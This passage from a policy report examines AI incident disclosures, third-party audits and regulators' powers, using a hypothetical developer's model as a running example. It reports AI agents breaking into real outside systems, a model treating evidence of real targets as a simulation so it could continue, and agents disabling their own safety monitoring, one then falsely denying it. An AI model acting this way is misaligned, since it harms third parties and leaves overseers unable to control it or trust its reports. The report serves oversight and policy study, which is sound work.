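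OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published report, and it limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to 30 snippets. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where the report notes it. They also admit that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in affected some judgement calls in drafting and editing, but they stand by their findings.

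Readers on the forum LessWrong were harsher. One commented on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning* that a report OpenAI could edit, written by people who depend on the company's goodwill for future access, "cannot be called an independent report in any sense". That overstates the case, because the report includes much that embarrasses OpenAI and discloses the limits placed on the investigation. But the commenter was right that OpenAI chose what the investigators could examine.

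The public still learned a lot from the outside report that was not in OpenAI's own. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI's report was 37 pages long and the outside report, published the same day, was 91. A critic complained in *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* that the company's report quoted essentially none of the models' reasoning. OpenAI's accompanying blog post quotes some, but far less than the investigators do.

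### Anthropic's search through old transcripts

OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to review its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes the review, which began on July 23 and covered 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By July 24, the company had found three incidents in which Claude models gained access to the real systems of three organisations.

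The models' instructions described the exercise as a simulation with no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that had built the tests, had left the connection open. The earliest incidents dated from April, so evidence of them had been in Anthropic's files for about three months before a one-day search found it. Anthropic began notifying the three organisations on July 27. The two it had reached by July 30 hadn't noticed anything.

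That search missed a fourth incident, from January, which went unnoticed for about seven months. Anthropic found it in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, an outside reviewer, when it came across another set of tests with internet access. METR had not yet reported anything.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts from hacking tests, other tests and training. Software flagged 9.2 million of them, or about 2%, for signs of internet access such as web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

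Finding all four again is encouraging, but a search that catches only 80% of such incidents would still find all four about 41% of the time. Claude was also reviewing the work of other Claude models, which raises the same concern as using GPT-5.6 Sol at OpenAI.

### Why Anthropic changed its explanation

In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models repeatedly referred to the targets in their reasoning as part of a simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that account and acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude had written.

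The new explanation came from experiments as well as from reading the transcripts. Anthropic restarted models partway through the old transcripts and changed the evidence the models saw. When the environment looked more clearly real, Claude Mythos 5 became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but mostly carried on. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic also gave separate copies of Mythos 5 individual results from the incident, without the earlier context. These copies were much more likely to recognise a real system than Mythos 5 had been at the time. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted the evidence in a way that let it continue, and had been reckless.

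The transcripts were the same in July and September, but a quick reading had supported the wrong conclusion. Correcting it required a saved copy of the model, which METR's investigators did not have at OpenAI. This is a good reason to preserve any model involved in a serious incident, even one the company never released.

Automated monitors can make the same mistake as human readers. Anthropic tested a new monitor that reads models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it relied on reasoning that described the targets as simulated. A monitor that checks actions against network logs would be less likely to make this mistake.

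Anthropic could not identify a single cause in the model's training. It signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents over eight weeks, with an option to extend. The terms are broader than OpenAI's and cover transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

At least one incident happened outside a hacking test. On July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carrying them out, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved* (2026). One page was on a police website about unsolved murders. Claude filled in a form there and indicated that it might have information about a case.

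*Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Anthropic told the police about the false tip on October 7. That was 81 days after the model sent it. The police then found the tip in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) covers their complaint about the delay. The dates don't show how long Anthropic took to find the tip and how long it then took to report it. The July review could not have found the tip, because that review covered only hacking tests.

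Two days later, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which sorts these actions into four categories, including sending sensitive forms and working around limits on data access. Some cases involved US government websites. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal, briefed the White House and notified the agencies. It did not name the affected organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

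That is a fair reason for secrecy, but it means outsiders can't check whether "minimal" is accurate. In Philadelphia, the police could confirm from their own records that no detective had wasted time on the tip.

### OpenAI's later disclosures and the Medicare portal

In September, OpenAI published six reports of unexpected or concerning behavior by its models, according to Fortune. By October 16 the number of published cases had grown to 19, most of them from May or June, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The delay in publishing them may partly reflect a new search of old records. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI used what it had learned to improve its automated monitors, then ran them over records of past training and tests.

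Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) that, in one of the June incidents, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and that the Australian government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". A government that learns of a breach three months late may have trouble checking whether the effects were minor, because its system logs may no longer go back that far.

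In the same month, OpenAI asked the US Congress for clear rules on reporting incidents. Its proposals included prompt written notice when a model gets around security controls (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*).

In two cases that OpenAI described on October 20, agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). Such cases are worrying because a company can still have complete transcripts but lose the alert that would prompt someone to read them.

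### How long the evidence waited

| Incident | When it happened | When the developer found it | When the affected organisation learned of the developer's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | July 11–13 | July 20 | July 20, after detecting the break-in itself |
| Anthropic's first three cases | April or later | July 24 | From July 27 |
| Anthropic's fourth case | January | August | By September 9 |
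| Philadelphia tip | July 18 | By October 7 | October 7 |
| Medicare portal | June | By September | September |

The incident discovered fastest was the one whose victim had noticed and announced the attack, although OpenAI's own alert on July 19 started the investigation. Anthropic looked for its first three cases because of a rival's announcement, and found the fourth because METR needed files. Neither company found its incidents through a routine check of old transcripts. Larkfield could cheaply do better by running an automated search after every test for contact with any system outside the test, and by naming one person who must read the results and decide whom to tell.

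### Incidents that nobody disclosed

These are all cases that companies found and chose to publish, or that somebody else would probably have exposed, so they can't show how many other incidents happened. They also make records look more useful than they are, because an incident that left no transcript, or only an altered one, is much less likely to reach the list.

The published list appears to be incomplete. The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. Victims can't be relied on to report the missing incidents, since the police and the two organisations Anthropic first reached had noticed nothing. Outside testers can sometimes report them, but they see only the tests they run. On August 4, the UK AI Security Institute disclosed that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's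 own tests, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

The number of incidents a company publishes is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. Anthropic found its fourth case by searching more thoroughly, and a company that never searched its transcripts would have nothing to report. Before comparing two companies' totals, a regulator should ask each one how many transcripts it searched, what it searched for, and how many known incidents the search missed.

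## What does a third-party audit add to records and reviews?

Anthropic found its January break-in while collecting transcripts for METR, before METR had reported anything. An outside examination can help before it starts, because someone has to go through the files to prepare for it.

Auditors depend on those files just as much. If a company kept no test evidence, an auditor could only ask people what they had done, and most would honestly describe what they believed had happened. Larkfield's managers, for example, would say that L4 scored 45% and stayed below the threshold.

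No American state yet requires both outside audits and the retention of test evidence. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that Illinois is the first state to require yearly outside audits. But Illinois doesn't require developers to keep the evidence of their tests. When the audits start in 2028, auditors will have a right to read developers' files, but developers may not have kept many.

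### An audit of one promise

Suppose Larkfield's framework also promises that a filter will block at least 95% of requests for help with break-ins, and that staff will check the filter every week on every route people use to reach L4. An auditor first turns these promises into yes-or-no questions. Did staff check the filter each week on each route? Did the filter block at least 95% of these requests? If it didn't, did anybody act?

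An auditor can check which records should exist. The safety team lists four routes, which makes 208 checks in a year. The auditor asks the billing department for every account that uses L4, instead of relying on a list from the team under examination, and finds a fifth route, for contractors who grade L4's answers. Nobody has ever checked the filter there. A company could realistically miss this, since Anthropic's bioweapon filters were off for contractors for eleven months.

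**Sampled evidence.** The auditor picks 30 of the 208 checks at random and opens the log for each one instead of trusting the weekly summary. If a tenth of all the checks had failed or never happened, a sample of 30 would include at least one of them about 97% of the time. Twenty-eight logs are in order, one is missing, and one shows that the filter blocked only 91%, although that week's summary reads "passed". Two problems in 30 suggest about 14 among all 208, but the true number could be nearly 40.

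The engineer who ran the 91% check explains in an interview that she repeated it two days later and got 96%. A log of the repeat exists, so the auditor accepts her account but notes that the summary left out the first result. A manager is sure that the missing check took place, but the auditor still counts it as missing because there is no log of it.

The auditor runs a new test by writing 400 requests that Larkfield has never seen and sending them through each route. The filter blocks 95% to 97% of them on the four known routes and 4% on the contractors' route, which clearly fails to meet the 95% promise. With 400 requests, the margin of error is about two percentage points, so the auditor can't be sure that every known route meets the promise.

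Financial auditors choose between a clean opinion, a qualified one (fine except for a stated problem), an adverse one, and a refusal to give an opinion because the evidence is too thin. Larkfield's auditor gives a qualified opinion, with the fifth route as the exception. Contractors account for perhaps 1% of L4's use, which an accountant might consider too small to matter, but somebody who wants help with a break-in needs only one open route. A stricter auditor might therefore give an adverse opinion.

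Without the logs, the auditor would still have found the fifth route and the 4%. But the new test measures the filter only on the day of the visit, so the auditor would have had only people's memories as evidence about the rest of the year.

Gomez and colleagues sort the information an auditor might see into four kinds. They wrote about internal auditors, who work for the company's board, but the list also applies to external auditors.

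| Kind of information | Examples | What it gave Larkfield's auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Safety policies, organisation charts | The promise, and who was responsible for it |
| Procedural | Internal reports, system documentation | How staff were meant to run the check |
| Operational | Interviews, incident records, test outputs | The explanation for the 91% result |
| Technical | Logs, monitoring systems, code | The 91% result, and the gap where a log should be |

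An auditor who stopped at policies and internal reports would have given Larkfield a clean opinion.

### Keeping a promise that is too weak

Suppose Larkfield fixes the contractors' route and, for a year, keeps its promise to block 95% of attempts. An attacker who words the same request in 20 different ways, each with an independent 5% chance of getting past the filter, still has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. An audit of adherence would miss this because it checks only whether Larkfield kept its promise.

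Judging whether 95% is adequate takes different skills. The auditor would need to know how attackers behave, how much L4 helps them and how much risk the public should accept. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to do some of this by judging companies against regulations and industry best practice as well as the companies' own policies. If most developers blocked 99.9% of such requests, Larkfield's auditor could at least report that 95% was unusually low.

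METR judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research, partly because the staff survey behind that conclusion had a small sample and loosely worded questions. The weak survey did not break a rule, so an auditor with a list of requirements might have passed it.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, doubts that the science is ready for auditors to "verify" much about the largest risks. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't make structured claims that anyone could clearly confirm or refute, and that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. She would rather the evidence be public than rely on experts' private judgement.

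Her objection is much stronger against audits of adequacy than against audits of adherence. An auditor can find out whether Larkfield ran 208 checks without any new science. But if a report mixes the two kinds of audit, a regulator may give an expert's guess about the danger the same weight as a count of log files.

### What Illinois will require

The bill the Illinois General Assembly passed requires each large frontier developer to "annually retain a third party to perform an independent audit". The duty begins on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. The bill sets no deadline for the auditor to finish.

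The auditor checks compliance with one section of the act, which requires the company to write and follow a framework, review it every year, publish transparency reports and send the state summaries of internal risks. The duties to report safety incidents and protect whistleblowers are in other sections. The auditor would still see some of how the company handles incidents, because the framework must describe how the company responds to them, and the company must do what its framework describes.

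The section of the law covered by the audit also bans false or misleading statements. Under a law like this, an auditor would have had good reason to compare the public and private versions of Anthropic's August report, because they described the speed-up in AI research with different degrees of confidence.

The developer must provide "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of anything it published. The clause doesn't mention interviews or testing the model. An auditor could argue that both are necessary, but a company that wanted a narrow audit could argue that people aren't "materials". It may also insist that the auditor work on its premises and take no notes.

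To keep the auditor independent, the act bars the auditor and the developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer still chooses the auditor and can hire a different one the next year. The act doesn't define "financial interest", so it is unclear whether an auditor could also sell the developer other services. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year in an accounting scandal. An auditor with that much other work from a client could lose it by writing an unfavorable report, even if the audit fee is fixed.

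The auditor's report must say whether the company "substantially complied", explain any material deviations, and assess the company's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior people responsible have real power. It must name the people who worked on the audit and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General.

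Larkfield's auditor could include all the findings about the filter in this report, but the law doesn't require an opinion on whether 95% was the right promise. The assessment of internal controls comes closest to such an opinion. An auditor could use it to point out that Larkfield never saved the logs for some of its checks, even though no law required the company to save them.

The audit must follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". In American accounting, "generally accepted auditing standards" are professional rules for auditing financial statements. Someone auditing an AI company can borrow much of what they say about planning, evidence and documentation. Accountants also have standards for checking other kinds of claim, such as the international standard ISAE 3000, which firms use for sustainability reports. But to use these standards, the auditor must already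 have suitable criteria to measure the company against. The standards don't specify how many attempts a hacking test should allow or how hard testers should try to bring out a model's abilities, so two auditors could follow them faithfully and still disagree about L4.

The framework and audit duties start on the same day, so a company could hire its first auditor before it has any history of following a framework under Illinois law. Most of these companies already have frameworks under California's law, but the first audit reports will probably still cover more policy documents than test files.

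### Audit clauses in earlier bills

The contents Illinois requires in an audit report closely resemble those listed in SB 1047, the California bill vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would also have required a state agency to write binding rules for its yearly audits. The Illinois audit clause has no such requirement, so Illinois adopted the audit but left auditors to work out the rules themselves.

Legislators removed the audit from the next two bills before they became law. Drafts of California's SB 53 delayed it until 2030, and the final version dropped it. New York's RAISE Act also started with a yearly audit, but legislators cut it before the Governor signed the first version in December 2025, not in the March 2026 amendment. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates had pushed for the audit in both states.

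California also considered a voluntary approach. The original 2025 version of SB 813 would have let developers seek certification from state-approved private bodies and given certified developers some protection in lawsuits. A company that doubted it could pass would not have applied. Certifiers competing for a few rich customers would also have had a reason to be lenient.

Illinois could eventually let developers follow federal audit requirements instead of its own. The federal law, regulation or guidance document would have to require outside audits that are at least substantially equivalent, and meet some other conditions. The comparison covers audits of a company's risk assessments and of its incident reporting, although auditors under the Illinois law don't have to examine the incident reports.

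### How much an auditor takes on trust

Two audits with the same conclusion can deserve very different amounts of confidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to express the difference. The last column applies these levels to Larkfield's filter.

| Level | What the auditor does | When | At Larkfield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Relies heavily on information from the company, mainly about one system | Now, for frontier AI in general | Accepts the list of four routes and checks those |
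| 2 | Sees more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and looks at the whole company | Soon, for the most advanced developers | Gets the billing records and finds the fifth route |
| 3 | Takes still fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible | Checks the billing records against the computers that run L4 |
| 4 | Can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible | Can show that Larkfield faked nothing and hid no other copy of L4 |

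The levels are useful to a regulator, who can learn little from a clean level 1 report about a company that wants to cheat. Level 1 may be acceptable if most failures are honest mistakes like Larkfield's crashed servers, but it would be a poor basis for an international agreement to limit AI development, where each side would expect the other to cheat if it could.

Illinois's law doesn't require audits to reach a particular level. A thorough auditor could reach level 2 with the access the law grants, while a lazy one might not get past level 1, and both would report that the company had substantially complied.

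Internal auditors can cover part of the period between outside audits. They normally report to the board, not to the managers whose work they check, and are meant to have unrestricted access to the company's information. A company can employ its own internal auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine a chief auditor on staff with outside specialists. Gomez and colleagues find that the combination allows more flexible access to secrets while keeping some independence.

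They also compare how quickly audits go out of date. An audit of a model's behavior goes out of date fastest, because people find new ways around safeguards and the company changes the model. An audit of the systems around the model, such as access controls and logging, stays current longer, and an audit of who can stop a release stays current longest. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out roughly every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases. Internal auditors could examine each release as it happens, and the outside auditor could recheck a random sample of their work once a year.

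This only works if the internal auditors are free to report bad news. A chief auditor whose bonus depends on the launch date has a financial reason not to report problems that could delay the launch.

### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic is a good test of what deep access can achieve without legal power. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working there from August 12 to October 29, 2026. METR held about 15 interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

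The evaluators saw information that was not in any public document. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what they saw, which includes benchmark scores for internal models and forecasts for a future one. Brinsa points out that they also learned when each model became available to most of Anthropic's staff, so they could place unreleased models on the same timeline as released ones. They worked from records and interviews, and neither asked for nor received a chance to try the unreleased models.

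The main public evidence is an index that combines a model's scores on many benchmarks. METR used it to compare progress since October 2025 with progress before then.

| Method | Estimated speed-up |
|---|---|
| Main analysis of Anthropic's index | 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse it | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
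| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. A reader who saw only the index could reasonably settle on a figure well below two. METR's higher confidence rests partly on material that the reader can't see. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that the details could speed up other AI developers.

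METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to combine it. This makes it more important for a second group of experts to see the evidence. For now, a regulator has to trust METR's judgement without knowing whether another competent team would share it.

METR could still disclose that Anthropic had used its right to redact, and whether a finding depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Larkfield's auditor could likewise state that the report omits the test requests and that the 4% result depends on them, so that officials would know what to ask for.

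The assessment also shows how much control a company keeps when it invites evaluators voluntarily. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped that part midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. METR also disclosed this, but it could not require Anthropic to continue that part. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the evaluators did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems.

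METR's main report assesses how fast research is moving, not whether Anthropic met a requirement, so it isn't quite an audit. METR's accompanying review of the August risk report is closer to one because it compares the same evidence with the early warning threshold in Anthropic's framework.

Two weeks before the assessment ended, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it was giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. It was also working with SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic said evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate, and cited a White House accord in which AI companies pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators.

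Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke METR's access at any time. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those companies' employees. Gyges thinks METR might have to withdraw from the work if it were held to the independence rules for accountants. Anthropic's chief executive has compared embedded evaluators with the government supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors have legal authority over the bank.

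One member of the METR team had discussed a job with Anthropic during the relevant period and declined an offer. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. Such conflicts are hard to avoid in a field this small. Brundage and colleagues recommend waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors in either direction.

The critics are right about authority, but the published results don't look like the work of a captive evaluator. METR criticised Anthropic's February report and told readers about the redactions. It agreed with the August report that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold. It also acknowledged that such criticism could affect its future access to companies, and a regulator shouldn't have to rely on an evaluator's willingness to take that risk.

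### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on auditor independence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain factories to have a yearly pollution audit, and each factory chose and paid its own auditor. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's pollution regulator to test a different arrangement over two years (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

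They took 473 plants and randomly assigned 233 of them to the new system. The other 240 carried on hiring auditors as before. The new system changed several things at once:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee.
- Engineers revisited a random selection of plants and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

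Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney smoke. Engineers who measured the same chimneys found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' readings fell just below the legal limit, so they counted as compliant. Under the new system, auditors were about 80% less likely to report a plant as compliant when it wasn't. The plants responded by cutting pollution by an average of 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants.

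Illinois bans fees that depend on the audit's result, but such a ban might not have helped much in Gujarat. A plant didn't need to write that condition into the contract if it could hire a different auditor the following year. Large AI developers in Illinois will also be able to change auditors.

The size of the effect in Gujarat probably doesn't carry over to AI audits. Some Gujarat auditors charged so little that they could hardly have done the measurements properly, while METR works without a fee and has a reputation to protect. Gujarat's auditors also measured a physical quantity against a legal limit, so an engineer could return to the chimney and show that a reading was wrong. A second team could check Larkfield's filter in a similar way by sending another 400 requests. An opinion that L4's overall risk is "low" can't be checked this way, because nobody has an instrument that measures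 overall risk.

Random assignment is harder when there are only a handful of developers and very few qualified auditors. If only three organisations could audit Larkfield and one had recently worked for it, the state would have only two to choose between at random. The central fund would be easier to copy. Illinois already requires large developers to pay a fee with their yearly disclosure statements, and a new law could use a similar fee to pay state-assigned auditors.

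Repeat measurements may be the most useful idea to borrow. The experiment tested the changes as a package, so we can't tell exactly how much each contributed, but auditors have an obvious reason to work properly if they know someone may repeat their work. With so few developers, checking one audit in five might mean checking one a year. Having a second team redo a small random part of every audit, such as five of the 30 filter checks in Larkfield's sample, would be better.

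### Cost, staff and secrets

The fee for an audit is unlikely to be the main problem for these companies. Illinois's audit duty covers only large developers, with yearly revenue above $500 million, and METR's work at Anthropic took roughly half a person-year, though a full audit of a framework would take longer. The more serious problem is that the company's own safety staff have to find and explain files when they could be testing the next model. Good records reduce this work because engineers don't have to reconstruct tests that were already logged.

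The shortage of auditors is harder to solve. People who understand frontier models well enough to audit them often work for the developers or want to, and the developers' pay is hard to match. MultiState points out that the 2028 start gives the field about a year and a half from the law's passage to build expertise. Illinois also lets audit firms contract with technical experts, so a large consulting firm could qualify by bringing in a few specialists. But such firms often have other business with AI companies. Accenture, for example, announced a partnership with Anthropic in 2025 to bring Claude to business customers.

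Brundage and colleagues recommend accrediting AI auditors and creating a body to check their work. Their model is the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Such a body could inspect a few AI audits each year and withdraw accreditation from careless firms. It would need staff with the same rare skills as the auditors, so it would make the shortage of qualified people slightly worse before it improved the quality of audits.

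Each auditor with access to a company's secrets is another target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed two security incidents of its own. In March, attackers stole its access key for public models. In May, other attackers probed its systems and tried to reach internal data through an endpoint left exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it considered both incidents near misses.

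Keeping everything on the developer's premises, as Illinois allows, lowers the risk of a leak. But an auditor who isn't allowed to take notes or copies can't later show how they reached their opinion, and a second team can't recheck it. This is why accountants who audit American public companies must keep their working papers for seven years. Larkfield could keep the auditor's papers in a sealed archive in its own building, and the auditor could take away a hash of them to show later whether anyone had changed them.

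A clean audit can also make people less careful. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification, and customers may take "verified" to mean "safe". The auditor can limit this misunderstanding by stating on the first page what the audit covered, how much information the auditor accepted without checking, and that nobody judged whether the company's rules were strict enough.

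Audit opinions should also expire automatically once an important assumption no longer holds, as Brundage and colleagues recommend. Larkfield's auditor could state that the opinion on the filter applies to L4 as tested, and only until the company changes the filter, adds a route or releases L5.

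## How can regulators obtain and use this material?

When Anthropic dropped part of METR's assessment midway, METR could not compel the company to continue. Public authorities have legal powers to compel companies, but some can get the same records much more easily than others. The EU's AI Office can require a company to hand over test documents and can fine it for refusing. State offices in California, New York and Illinois mostly receive short reports. An official there who wants the 200 transcripts of the L4 test will normally need a subpoena, a legal order to produce evidence.

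### From a question to a fine in the EU

The AI Office prefers to start by talking to developers. On its AI Act help site, the European Commission calls these "technical compliance dialogues" a "first tool of choice". The office held them for a year before its enforcement powers began on August 2, 2026, and said it would continue them afterwards.

Suppose Larkfield's Model Report gives L4's score as 45%, and one of the five sample transcripts ends in a connection error. An official could raise this in a dialogue, and a cooperative company would send the other 195 transcripts. If Larkfield stalled, the office could turn to the formal steps described by Christoph (2026), in *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*:

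1. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the office can require Larkfield to supply documents such as the transcripts and the grading script.
2. If the answers are insufficient, or the Act's scientific panel raises an alert about a large-scale risk, Article 92 lets the office test L4 itself or appoint independent experts to do it. It can ask for access to the source code.
3. If it finds a breach or a serious risk, Article 93 lets it require Larkfield to comply, add safeguards, restrict sales of L4 or withdraw it.
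4. Under Article 101, the Commission can fine Larkfield up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Larkfield could offer commitments before the third step, and the Commission could make them legally binding and close the matter.

Article 101 sets the same ceiling on fines, 3% of turnover, for refusing to supply information, giving misleading answers or denying access to a model as for the other breaches. Christoph instead gives a lower ceiling for refusing to supply information, 1% of turnover or €7.5 million. A lower fine for refusing would tempt a company with a damaging file to withhold it and pay the fine.

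None of these powers can recover deleted transcripts, and a new test of L4 wouldn't explain the old result. The powers also don't yet cover some models. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that providers of models released before August 2, 2025 generally have until August 2027 to comply.

### The AI Office's first requests

The AI Office sent its first formal requests on August 24, 2026, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. Companies with the most capable models got extra questions about their duties on testing, risk reduction and security. Mills (2026) counts more than 30 recipients in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* but dates the letters to September 1.

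In October, a commissioner disclosed that the office had also sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins. The office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The following month, the Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU, and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026).

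Lawyers disagree about whether the AI Act covers these incidents, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). One likely difficulty is that many of the Act's duties begin when a company puts a model on the EU market, but most of the agents in the Hugging Face attack ran on a research model that OpenAI had never released. The office may therefore have stronger formal powers over a test file than any other regulator, yet still face a dispute about whether it can use them for the tests that went most wrong.

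In September a Commission spokesman said it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). The Commission's record under the Digital Services Act suggests a slower pace. Christoph points out that it opened cases against several large online platforms soon after the act began to apply to them, but none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year.

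Staffing may limit the office more than the law. Christoph describes the unit for the riskiest models as small, and cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, Pour Demain and other groups have since asked EU leaders to build the capacity to check companies' claims, including those about test results. They argue that the most demanding duties still rest on what companies declare about themselves. Even if the office obtained all 200 of Larkfield's transcripts, someone would need the time and skill to review them and notice the crashed servers.

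### What the state offices receive

| | California | New York (from 2027) | Illinois (from 2027) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Receiving office | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency; incident reports also go to the Attorney General |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Regular confidential reports | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use | Summaries of risks from internal use |
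| Clear right to request test files | No | No | No |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. In Illinois, the framework and audit duties do not start until 2028.

Any of these offices could ask Larkfield for the L4 transcripts, but Larkfield could refuse. The Attorney General might argue that a very thin summary is not the "compliant document" the law requires, but winning that argument would produce a better summary rather than the transcripts.

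New York has slightly more control than California. Under New York State's *Section 1422* (2026), a company needs the office's agreement to send its internal-risk summaries less often than every three months, while in California it only has to tell the state. Under *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1429* (2026), the office may also consider requiring more information after an incident or requiring companies to send in their frameworks.

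### Subpoenas, lawsuits and evidence

An attorney general can get documents without suing. California served an investigative subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026), about seven weeks before the state filed its lawsuit. New York and Illinois have similar powers under their general fraud and consumer protection laws. If a company ignores a subpoena or answers it badly, the state has to ask a court to enforce it, which takes time.

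A lawsuit is a second way to obtain this material. Each side can demand documents from the other and question witnesses under oath, a stage called discovery in American law. A judge can settle arguments over secrets by reading the disputed pages in private or by limiting who sees them.

Until Larkfield receives a subpoena or expects a lawsuit, it can probably delete the L4 transcripts lawfully, because no state law makes it keep them. After that, courts can penalise it for destroying relevant evidence. An official who suspects a problem should therefore first send the company a letter telling it to preserve its files, which takes very little time or money.

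Most internal records can easily become evidence, because courts generally accept routine business records if a witness can explain how staff made and kept them. Automatic transcripts fit this rule well, especially with a dated hash, but a memo written after the subpoena arrived does not. The state would also need an expert to explain to a judge the difference between a crashed server and a failed attack.

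Companies may try to keep their own investigations confidential by having lawyers run them, since communications for legal advice are usually protected from disclosure. This doesn't always work. In 2020, a US federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over an outside firm's report on a data breach. Capital One's lawyers had commissioned the report, but the court ruled that it wasn't protected because the bank would have needed much the same report anyway.

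### Proving that Larkfield broke its own framework

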